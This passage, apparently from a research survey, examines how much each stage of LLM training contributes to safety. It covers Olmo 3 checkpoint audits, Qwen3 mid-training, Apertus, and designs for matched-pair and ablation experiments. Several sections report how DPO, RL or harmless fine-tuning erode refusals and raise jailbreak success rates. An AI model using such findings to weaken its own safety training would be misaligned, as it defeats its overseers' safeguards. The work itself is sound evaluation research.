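Developers can also rewrite harmful documents into safer ones, or insert safety judgements into the training text. *Beyond Safe Data* tests the second method on a model with 1.7 billion weights. A classifier adds a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each passage of up to about 100 words, and an unsafe label comes with a marker that ends the document. A base model trained this way learns to stop when its own text turns harmful. Someone scoring it would probably see short, harmless fragments and might mistake them for the ordinary behaviour of a model without safety training.

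*Safety Mid-Training* goes further and trains the base model on refusals. Its data comes from about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them harmful. For each prompt, the base model writes a short document about the request and its possible consequences, then a reasoned answer, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Another model filters the results. The answers are in chat format, so the finished "base" model has been trained on tens of thousands of chat refusals before SFT begins.

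Models with and without this mid-training then went through the same kind of SFT, half of it on safety examples. The table shows average unsafe rates over seven sets of harmful requests.

| Qwen3 model | Original base | Original base after SFT | Mid-trained base | Mid-trained base after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| 4B | 34.1% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| 8B | 25.4% | 12.6% | 4.9% | 3.4% |

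For the 4B model, SFT lowers the unsafe rate by 23.3 points when it starts from the original base and by 1.1 points when it starts from the mid-trained one. For the 1.7B model, SFT on the mid-trained base appears to raise the rate slightly. The final 4B model's unsafe rate is 28.6 points lower than the original base's, but most of the safety training had already happened before SFT began. An evaluator who received only the mid-trained base and the final model would therefore wrongly conclude that safety training hardly matters.

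The same concern applies to the scores of Olmo 3's base model, whose mid-training data included part of the Tülu 3 set, and of any base model whose developer doesn't describe its mid-training. Even the "original" Qwen3 models may include some safety measures, given the Qwen team's filtering.

The study also shows how far a base model's score can be from that of an assistant trained without harmful requests. When the researchers fine-tuned the original 4B base only on general prompts, its unsafe rate fell from 34.1% to 13.6% if the model had written its own example answers and to 29.1% if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them. The 1.7B model's rate fell from 30.4% to 26.3% with its own answers but rose to 37.3% with Claude's. These assistants did have some safety training, since their example answers included reasoning about the consequences of helping. But the scores differ too much for a base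 model's score to be used as an estimate of U(without) for an assistant. Models pretrained with and without safety data can serve as matched pairs instead, where these exist.

### A checklist for reporting a base-model score

- Name the exact checkpoint and list any filtering, rewriting, refusals or safety examples in its pretraining and mid-training data. Write "unknown" where the developer hasn't said.
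- Print the whole prompt format, including every worked example, and state whether any example is a refusal.
- Score the model in at least two formats, such as a plain template and a set of worked examples, and report both results.
- State the length limit, where you cut each output, and whether you removed repetitions of the prompt.
- Count refusals, harmful help, harmless or vague answers, and off-topic text separately. Put a response that refuses and then helps under harmful help.
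- Name the judge and check a sample of its decisions by hand, using text from the base model and not only from assistants.
- Send harmless requests in the same format, and report how many got a usable answer and how many got a refusal.
- Give the number of requests, the margin of error and a separate result for each set of requests.
- Run the final model in the base model's format as well as its own, without outer safeguards, so that a change of prompt can't pass for an effect of training.
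- Describe the difference between the two models as the effect of everything that happened after the base checkpoint, not as the contribution of safety training.

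## Comparing training stages in Pythia, OLMo and Llama

Outsiders can measure how a model's unsafe rate changes between training stages if its developer has released the checkpoints. The checkpoints available for the best-known open families come from different parts of training. In the table, 1B means one billion weights and 1M means one million.

| Family | Sizes | Up to the base model | After the base model | Training data |
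|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Several | Many checkpoints from pretraining | Nothing official | Public |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and larger | Final base model | Final instruct model | Not public |
| Tülu 3 | 8B and larger | Llama 3.1's base model | SFT, DPO, RL | Public for post-training |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | Many checkpoints and the final base | SFT, DPO, RL | Public |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Many checkpoints and the final base | SFT, DPO and RL for both Instruct and Think; RL-Zero (7B) | Public |
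| Apertus | 8B and 70B | Base model | Final assistant; an SFT checkpoint appears in one study | Public |
| DataDecide | 1B and smaller | Three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes | Nothing official | Public |

Pythia lets researchers study how a model develops during pretraining, but anyone who wants a safety-trained Pythia has to do the post-training themselves. With Llama, outsiders can measure only the overall effect of Meta's post-training, because Meta released no checkpoints from partway through it.

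Tülu 3 partly fills that gap. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained Meta's Llama base model with an open recipe and released the checkpoints from every stage. The result is a different assistant from Meta's, so these checkpoints show the effects of this recipe, not of Meta's own post-training.

Complete sequences like this are uncommon. For *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) needed them to study how models respond to dialect. They used ten: six from OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, three from Tülu 2 and 3, and Zephyr. They didn't include Apertus, a multilingual Swiss model family.

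Newer releases in these families include Olmo 3.1, which has a 32B Think model with a longer RL run, and Apertus 1.5. DataDecide was built for comparing pretraining data, but in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave each of its 75 final 1B models the same SFT and DPO in two separate runs. They released the resulting 150 safety-trained models.

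### The audit of twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints

The most detailed public measurement of safety by training stage comes from Latif and colleagues, who tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests in English. One is SORRY-Bench, which has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, although a loading error left out four of them. The other is the 1,200 public demonstration prompts of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

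Each checkpoint answered each prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the final answer gave substantive harmful help. No human checked the labels. For comparison, the table also gives SORRY-Bench results from that benchmark's own judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model that decides whether a response fulfils the request.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
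|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL (final) | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL (final) | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
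| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero, mix | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

The developers made the RL-Zero models by running RL directly on the base model, with no SFT or DPO. These models show how some kinds of RL affect the unsafe rate without the safety examples in those two stages.

For the Instruct and Think models, a stage's share of the total reduction is

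share = (rate before the stage − rate after it) / (base rate − final rate)

The next table applies this to the figures from Claude Haiku 4.5. A minus sign means the unsafe rate fell. The percentages are each stage's share of the overall fall, so a stage that raised the rate has a negative share. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model and test | SFT | DPO | RL | Base to final |
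|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | −36.0 points (103%) | +2.3 (−7%) | −1.4 (4%) | −35.1 |
| Instruct, AILuminate | −30.6 points (120%) | +4.1 (−16%) | +0.9 (−4%) | −25.6 |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | −30.1 points (96%) | +3.3 (−11%) | −4.6 (15%) | −31.4 |
| Think, AILuminate | −21.6 points (107%) | +4.4 (−22%) | −2.9 (14%) | −20.1 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the net reduction in one of the four rows. In the other three, SFT's reduction is larger than the net reduction because DPO then reverses part of it.

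Because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, the 36.0-point drop on SORRY-Bench comes from two rounds of SFT. The first lowered the rate by 30.1 points, from 39.0% to 8.9%, and the second lowered it by another 5.9, to 3.0%. The second round also taught the model to answer without reasoning first, so we can't attribute even those 5.9 points entirely to its safety examples.

The base model received the requests in a raw completion format, while the later checkpoints received them in a chat template. Changing the base model's format could change every share in the table, but not the differences in points between later checkpoints.

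### How much of this is noise

A second run of the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the same settings gave unsafe rates of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% on AILuminate, compared with 3.0% and 4.8% in the first run. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench responses and 55% of the AILuminate responses were identical in the two runs. The final Instruct model also scored 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, so the apparent rise after SFT from 3.0% (13 of 436 prompts) to 3.9% (17 prompts) may be just noise.

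On AILuminate the rise is much too large for that. Latif and colleagues also tested the SFT checkpoint at several higher temperatures, which make its choice of words more random. At temperatures up to 1.0, the usual maximum, its unsafe rate stayed between 5.2% and 6.4%, compared with 9.8% for the final model.

The increase after DPO is reasonably well supported. On SORRY-Bench, the increases of 2.3 and 3.3 points are smaller than their 95% margins of error, which are about 2.6 and 4.1 points if the two sets of responses are independent. On AILuminate, the increases of 4.1 and 4.4 points exceed margins of about 2.0 and 2.9. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the increases were more than 10 points for both models.

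*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also provides some support from an older family. It describes refusals eroding in OLMo 2 1B during DPO.

DPO has this effect even though safety prompts make up about twice as large a share of Instruct's DPO data as of its SFT data. One possible reason is that, at least for Think, the preferred answer to a safety prompt wasn't necessarily a refusal. DPO may also have made the model better at answering any request, including a harmful one. Ettinger and colleagues report gains for Olmo 3 Think at every stage of post-training.

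The effect of RL is less clear. On Instruct, it is within the noise on both tests. RL lowered Think's unsafe rate by 4.6 points on SORRY-Bench, just outside the margin of error, and by 2.9 points on AILuminate, at the edge of the margin. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the fall was much larger, from 46.3% to 34.6%. The RL data has no safety category, so Think probably didn't become safer at this stage through safety training in the usual sense. It may have become safer because the model that graded chat answers gave refusals high scores.

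The choice of judge affects the size of the total reduction more than any of the factors above. From base to final Instruct, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell by 90% when scored by Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56% when scored by the benchmark's own judge. For Think, the figures are 81% and 38%. With both judges, SFT produced most of the reduction and DPO reversed part of it, so the audit is better evidence for the pattern across stages than for any particular percentage.

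### The same stages in other languages

A second study, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), tested some of the same stages with different prompts and a different judge. Its prompts were harmful requests translated into dozens of languages, sometimes with the people, groups or places in them replaced by local ones. It scored base, SFT and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, and base and final checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B. The final Olmo model had been through both DPO and RL, so the study can't separate the effects of those two stages.

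The first two measures in the table come from existing multilingual tests. They are the success rate of harmful prompts written to attack models and the rate of toxic text. The third is the average rate of unsafe responses in languages other than English, measured on translated requests from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack prompts: base, SFT, final | Toxic text: base, SFT, final | Translated WildGuard: SFT, final |
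|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.7%, 6.8%, 2.1% | 45.9%, 13.3%, 7.0% | 5.6%, 15.1% |
| Apertus | 12.2%, 1.7%, 0.7% | 45.9%, 7.8%, 4.7% | 11.0%, 10.5% |
| Apertus v1.5 | 0.4%, 1.5%, 0.5% | 7.9%, 12.1%, 7.8% | 5.7%, 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8%, none, 0.8% | 48.2%, none, 4.4% | none, 10.5% |

The two studies agree that post-training as a whole makes Olmo 3 safer. They also agree that the SFT checkpoint is safer than the final one on the translated WildGuard requests, where the difference is large (5.6% against 15.1%). On the attack prompts and the toxicity test, however, the final model is the safest of the three.

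The WildGuard result calls for caution because the requests come from the training part of WildGuardMix. That part is also in Tülu 3's safety data, and the Olmo team reused Tülu 3's safety prompts. Olmo 3 may therefore have learned during SFT to refuse the English originals of some test prompts. If later training weakened those learned refusals, the unsafe rate would rise more on these requests than on new ones.

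The refusal rates on the study's harmless requests fit this explanation. Neuwinger and colleagues made these requests by taking harmful ones and replacing only the words that made them harmful. In English, the SFT checkpoint refused 45.5% of those based on WildGuard, and the final model refused 12.9%. A model that had memorised the wording of the harmful requests would be likely to refuse the harmless versions too.

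However, Olmo's over-refusal also fell on tests with no such connection, from 10.4% to 3.2% on XSTest and from 19.2% to 9.0% on the harmless requests of JailbreakBench. A simpler explanation is that the stages after SFT made the model more likely to answer in general, including some requests it should have refused. OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, is an exception to the pattern in most of the other tests, with refusals rising from 10.1% to 52.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about a fifth of its supposedly harmless prompts are harmful, but that is too few to explain such a rise.

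These results also depend on an automated judge. When two other models re-judged a sample of the Apertus and Llama checkpoints' responses to harmful requests, their verdicts matched the original judge's 71% and 74% of the time.

An audit in English can also miss many failures of safety training. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of the 200 original English HarmBench requests, but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Estimating safety training's contribution from the English prompts alone would overstate it for most of the world's users.

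In the first version of Apertus, nearly all of the safety improvement came by the end of SFT, much as in Olmo 3. In version 1.5, the base model was already about as safe as the final assistant. It scored 0.4% on the attack prompts against the assistant's 0.5%, and 7.9% on toxic text against 7.8%, so the contribution of post-training, estimated by subtraction, was about zero.

That conclusion would almost certainly be wrong about safety training. The version 1.5 base model refused 29.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, while the SFT checkpoint refused 3.6%. A base model trained only on ordinary documents would be unlikely to refuse that often, so this one had probably been trained on refusals before post-training began, as the mid-trained Qwen3 models had.

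### Why the effect of SFT is not the effect of safety training

Only about one in twenty of Olmo 3's SFT examples concerns safety. To see what the 36-point fall on SORRY-Bench contains, suppose someone had run the same SFT with general examples only:

U(base) − U(SFT)
= [U(base) − U(general only)]
+ [U(general only) − U(SFT)]

The first bracket is the effect of general training, and the second is what the safety examples add to it. Only the second approximates D, the contribution of safety training. Nobody has released a general-only Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint, but the RL-Zero models give some idea of the range of possible answers.

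The two extremes are RL-Zero General, which the developers trained on a general mix of tasks, and RL-Zero IF, which they trained to follow precise instructions. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench are 55.7% and 10.3%. Using each in turn as the missing rate gives:

| Assumed rate after general SFT | Change from general examples | Change from safety examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.7% | +16.7 points | −52.7 points | −36.0 |
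| 10.3% | −28.7 points | −7.3 points | −36.0 |

The same measured fall could therefore mean that the safety examples removed 53 points or only 7. In the first case, general training made the base model more dangerous, and the safety examples also had to undo that increase. In the second, most of the reduction would have happened without the safety examples.

Neither figure is a good estimate, because RL on one kind of task is different from SFT on a broad mixture. The 55.7% is probably closer to what an unprotected assistant would do, since SORRY-Bench's own judge rated 89% of RL-Zero General's responses as fulfilling the request. The instruction-following model's low rate could come from refusals or from answers too poor to help anyone. However, *Safety Mid-Training* also reports a general-only rate below the base rate, for Qwen3 4B.

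Neuwinger and colleagues came close to making the missing measurement. They fine-tuned the Apertus base model on their own safety data, with and without general instruction data. In the mixed version, general instruction data made up 73.5% of the training signal, refusals of harmful requests made up 10.5%, and answers to harmless requests, many of them resembling the harmful ones, made up 16%.

| Fine-tuning data | HarmBench, unsafe | WildGuard, unsafe | Instruction-following score |
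|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 3.0% | 1.9% | 46.8 |
| Safety and general data | 3.3% | 2.6% | 67.8 |

The unsafe rates are averages over languages other than English. Adding the general data made the model much better at following instructions but hardly changed how often it gave harmful help. So once a model has had safety training, general training may add little to its unsafe rate. However, the study has no model trained on the general data alone, which would show what the safety data prevented.

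The difference between Instruct and Think has the same problem. On the prompts that both final models answered, Think was less safe by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. Latif and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. Instruct trained on about 110,000 safety examples of its own, on top of the 90,000 that both models had seen, which is an obvious alternative explanation for the gap. The two models also had different DPO data.

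### An ablation that would separate them

An ablation repeats training with one ingredient removed. The Olmo 3 data is public and labelled by category, so an outside team could run one for safety examples. They would replace every safety example with a general one, repeat the same training stages from the same base model, and compare the two final models.

Replacing the examples is better than deleting them, because both models then train on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. For Instruct, this means replacing about 90,000 examples in Think's SFT data, 110,000 in Instruct's own SFT data and 27,000 in the DPO data. The general examples need checking too, since the models that wrote them may have sometimes refused.

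To find out which stage the contribution comes from, the team could train four versions and run the same RL on each:

| | Safety pairs in DPO | General pairs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in SFT | A: the full recipe | B |
| General examples instead | C | D₀: no safety examples |

The unsafe rate of D₀ minus that of A measures the contribution of all the safety examples in post-training. The unsafe rate of B minus that of A measures the contribution of the safety pairs in DPO to a model that already has safety examples from SFT. If DPO raises the unsafe rate because its safety pairs are poorly chosen, B should be safer than A. If the general pairs are responsible, replacing the safety pairs won't help, and B may be less safe than A.

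Comparing Instruct with Think requires another experiment. The team would fine-tune two copies of the base model on the same prompts and final answers, keeping the written reasoning in one copy's training data and removing it from the other's. Any difference in safety would then come from the reasoning rather than from different safety examples.

Chang and colleagues have already done something similar to the SFT part in a smaller model. They used the recipe for OLMo 2 1B, which adds safety data during SFT from three public datasets, and stopped before RL, which adds no safety data. In one experiment they replaced Tülu 3's safety examples with the same number from other safety datasets and left DPO unchanged. That experiment compares two kinds of safety training, so it doesn't give D, but putting general examples in the same places would.

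Their results also show why the two models in such an experiment should start from the same base checkpoint. Across the 150 models, 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked came from the choice of pretraining data, 32% came from differences between pretraining runs on the same data, and 19% came from repeating post-training with the examples in a different order. These percentages are rough, and the interval for pretraining data runs from 12% to 70%. Using one base checkpoint removes the first two sources of variation, but measuring the third requires repeated post-training runs.

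Kou and colleagues repeated DPO on OLMo 2 1B with added examples meant to make the model match a user's dialect, and compared each run with a control that had the same number of ordinary examples. Their measure of matching rose by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027 in the four runs. A team that had done only the first run would have reported an effect three to four times as large as a team that had done only one of the others.

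Even with enough runs, this ablation would measure only the effect of the safety examples in post-training, because all four versions would inherit whatever the base model learned from the Tülu 3 examples in mid-training. Removing that influence would require repeating mid-training without those examples, then repeating the long-document stage.

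## Training a matched pair when none is released

The Olmo 3 ablation would require repeating several stages of training. A single round of fine-tuning on an open base model takes much less compute and can still produce two assistants that differ only in their safety training. Plaut fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and needed about 20 GPU-hours to train and test each version. At that rate, two versions with three runs each would take one GPU five days.

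### Designing the pair

Suppose a researcher has plenty of general examples and 4,000 safety examples. One copy of the base model, the safety arm, trains on 16,000 general examples and the 4,000 safety examples. Another copy, the helpful arm, trains on the same 16,000 general examples and another 4,000 general examples. These extra examples take the safety examples' positions in the training order, and both arms use the same learning rate, number of steps and random seed.

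The researcher then sends both models the same harmful and harmless requests in the same format. With U as the unsafe rate and O as the refusal rate on harmless requests,

D = U(helpful arm) − U(safety arm)

cost in over-refusal = O(safety arm) − O(helpful arm)

Without the harmless requests, a safety arm that refused everything would look perfect.

Some differences between the arms are hard to avoid. The helpful arm has 4,000 more general examples, which might make it a slightly better assistant. A third arm with only the 16,000 general examples would show whether the extra examples matter. Refusals also tend to be short, so equal numbers of examples can contain very different amounts of text. The researcher should report token counts along with example counts.

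As with the Olmo 3 ablation, the researcher should check the general examples for refusals, because refusals there would make D too small. The experiment measures only what the new safety examples add to the base model's earlier training.

Training each arm once gives no idea of how much D would change in a repeat. With n pairs, each using a different seed, the 95% margin on the average D is

margin = t × s / √n

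where s is the standard deviation of the n differences and t depends on n. If three pairs give differences of 48, 52 and 56 points, the average is 52, s is 4 and t is 4.3, so the margin is about 10 points. Five pairs with the same spread would halve it to about 5, partly because t falls to 2.8. Three pairs are enough to detect a 52-point effect but not a 5-point one.

A test that is too easy can also hide differences between models. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.7 billion weights that had different pretraining data. After the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, attack success rates were close to 0% for all of them, so this test alone would have suggested that the pretraining data made no difference. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, success rates ranged from about 8% to over 40%.

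The same thing can happen in a matched pair if the helpful arm rarely gives harmful help. Harder prompts or further training may reveal a difference, but the researcher should choose them before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough tests will eventually find a difference.

### Unequal data in a comparison of three methods

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on data much like that of the safety arm above: 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 from the BeaverTails safety dataset. It trained three versions of each model, one with ordinary SFT, one with SFT that included written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and one with ORPO, which, like DPO, trains on a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt.

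The unsafe rates in the table come from 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and 420 StrongREJECT prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The over-refusal rates come from 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | XSTest, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
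| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, before fine-tuning | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

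ORPO has the lowest unsafe rate in every comparison, but it was trained on different data. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, because ORPO needs pairs of answers, and all of them apparently came from BeaverTails. If so, ORPO trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts as the other versions and on no general ones. It also made fewer updates to the weights, about 262 compared with about 469 for SFT, based on the batch size and number of passes that the paper gives for Llama and Gemma. Some or all of ORPO's advantage could therefore come from its data.

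Some of it could also come from lost ability. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Llama version trained with ORPO scored 28.5% and the one trained with SFT scored 35.5%. Guessing would score about 25%.

Comparing the two kinds of SFT is fairer because both used the same prompts. Adding reasoning lowered over-refusal in all three models. Qwen's fell the most, from 62.4% to 24.0%, and Gemma's fell from 36.0% to 0.8%. Adding reasoning also cut Llama's and Gemma's unsafe rates on StrongREJECT by more than 20 points, but made much less difference on WildJailbreak. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the models trained on it also had more text to learn from, and that extra text came from a stronger model.

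None of this gives D for any of the models because every trained version had safety data, as in OpenAI's matched pair. Llama's rate on WildJailbreak fell 7.7 points from its starting rate after SFT, but that is the combined effect of 16,000 general prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Running the same SFT on 20,000 general prompts would supply the missing arm.

Qwen's starting point is also doubtful. The paper calls Qwen3-8B a base model in one place and a reasoning model in another, and the researchers could switch its reasoning mode on and off. Its initial unsafe rate on StrongREJECT was about half that of the other two models, and it refused far more harmless requests. Both results are what one would expect if it had already had safety training.

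Nguyen and colleagues trained each version once. Their 95% intervals, about 2 points either way on WildJailbreak and up to 6 on XSTest, come from resampling the prompts, so they don't cover differences between training runs. Even without retraining, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer between two runs of the Gemma version with ORPO.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

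A safety arm usually mixes safety and general examples, but a developer may instead do safety training first and helpfulness training second. Plaut tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and measured how much of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training.

The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk, so safety here mostly means avoiding careless actions rather than refusing harmful requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen agent guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order. After training, it asked the user for the dose.

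A judge scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut trained on 72 tasks and tested on the other 72, with three splits. Plaut used a second judge to test models trained on one judge's scores, so the models couldn't do well just by learning the first judge's biases.

If S is the safety score, the persistence of safety training is

P = [S(safety then helpful) − S(helpful)] / [S(safety) − S(helpful)]

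P is 1 if the later helpfulness training leaves the safety gain intact and 0 if it wipes the gain out. For Llama 3.1 8B in one setting, the average safety scores were 2.46 after safety training alone, 1.495 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.39 after safety and then helpfulness training:

P = (2.39 − 1.495) / (2.46 − 1.495) = 0.895 / 0.965 ≈ 0.93

Plaut tried two values of β, a DPO setting that limits how far training can move the model. A lower β allows more change. The average P was 0.84 with both values. When safety training came second, the corresponding averages for helpfulness were only 0.11 and 0.04.

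The result depends on whether the helpfulness training in the second stage was effective. Plaut doubts that it was ineffective but says he hasn't ruled this out. His published scores give some reason for concern. The table compares each model's P with the rise in its helpfulness score during the second stage, averaged over the two judges.

| Model | P, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness gained | P, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness gained |
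|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.06 |

Most of these gains are small on a scale from 0 to 3. At both values of β, the model that gained the most helpfulness kept the least of its safety gain. Helpfulness training also did little to make the original models more helpful. With β at 0.05, it raised helpfulness by 0.06 to 0.13 in three of them and lowered Llama's by about 0.3. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but stronger helpfulness training might well have removed more of the safety gain.

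Plaut points out that the limit set by β can't explain the persistence, because safety training changed the models a great deal under the same limit. This is a fair answer to one objection, but it doesn't show that the helpfulness data was equally effective.

The numerator of the formula is close to a matched-pair result. For Llama, adding safety training to helpfulness training raised the agent's score by about 0.9 points. But the agent with both had two rounds of training, while the helpfulness-only agent had one. Giving the helpfulness-only agent a second round of helpfulness training would make the comparison fairer.

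Plaut also trained the models on safety and helpfulness together. This version had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs of examples, depending on the judge, while the others had more than 10,000, so he made three passes over the smaller sets to compensate. None of the versions became both very safe and very helpful. The shortage of data is an obvious possible reason for the combined version.

### Changing only the end of pretraining

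Both arms of a matched pair normally start from the same base model. *Similar Models Learn Differently* instead gives slightly different base models the same post-training. The researchers made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers.

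All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data. After SFT, the web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2%. DPO then lowered the refusal rates of both, but more so for the web version. The table gives the fall in refusal rate during DPO, averaged over three seeds, and includes a version that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

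| Harmful requests | No extra pretraining | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 points | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Subtraction gives refusal rates on harmful requests after DPO of about 57% for the web version and about 64% for the safety version. The measured effect of the safety text on refusals was therefore about −1 point after SFT and +7 points after DPO, so comparing the models only after SFT would have missed the increase.

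BeaverTails was one source of the safety text, and 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts overlapped with that text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* removed the overlapping prompts before calculating these results. A team building a matched pair also needs to check for overlap between its safety text and its test prompts.

RL on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, gave a similar result. The web and safety versions learned the task about equally well, but the web version lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety version lost 6.1. The difference after DPO also appeared in Pythia 1B, where the web version lost 25.3 points and the safety version lost 10.5.

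The protection depended on the safety text coming last. In another experiment, two models trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusals by an average of about 21 points in the model that had the safety text last and 36 points in the one that had it first. Refusal phrases probably don't explain the protection. A version trained on discussions of how AI should behave had more explicit refusal language in its training data than the safety version, but it gained little or no protection overall.

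The benefit is smaller than it looks from the refusal rates. The safety version also kept more of its refusals of harmless or borderline requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. These models were also very weak. After SFT, the safety version scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so its answers to harmful requests might not have helped anyone much. An evaluator measuring D as a difference in unsafe rates might have found a value close to zero.

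The protection was also smaller in models with more pretraining. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion, 3.0 points when they followed 504 billion, and about half a point when they followed 4 trillion. At the last checkpoint, both versions still refused more than 99% of AdvBench requests after DPO, so that test could hardly have shown a difference. Late safety data can still matter in well-trained models. For example, mid-training on refusals in chat format greatly lowered the unsafe rates of the Qwen3 models.

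### Adding safety data to pretraining one step at a time

Maini and colleagues changed much more of the pretraining data. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained one model on the unfiltered text and another only on text that scored 0. For later versions, they had a language model rewrite moderately harmful text to explain its risks and turn the most harmful text into conversations in which someone refuses a request. They then added articles that explain why such requests are wrong. For the last version, they also inserted special tags at random points in harmful passages.

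All the versions then had instruction tuning with safety examples, followed by fine-tuning on harmless maths problems. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after that.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
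| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Harmfulness tags added | about 8% | about −12 |

These differences show how well each model's safety training withstood later fine-tuning, not how often the model gave harmful help as first released. The study also compared the base models by rewriting harmful requests as passages for them to continue. Attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the standard base model and 11% against the safety-pretrained one.

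Each change in the table is the effect of adding an ingredient to those already there, so adding them in a different order could have given different amounts. The paper says moral education brought the largest gain, but its 5.1-point reduction is the smallest of the four. The final step doesn't isolate the effect of tagging the pretraining data, because the models with tags also had tagged examples in their instruction tuning. When the researchers used tags only in instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, so tagging the pretraining data probably accounts for much of the improvement.

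Training on only the safest text seems to have made the model more vulnerable. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any. The filtered text also covered fewer subjects, which could have made the model worse in other ways. A 5-point difference might even be due to chance if each version was pretrained only once.

The model cards *safelm 1.7b* and *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, from the project's research group, locuslab, describe released models whose pretraining included rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Both list one random seed, 42, and 600 billion tokens of pretraining. Few outsiders could afford to repeat that pretraining, so released checkpoints are especially valuable here. But a matched pair also requires a model with the same pretraining except for the safety data.

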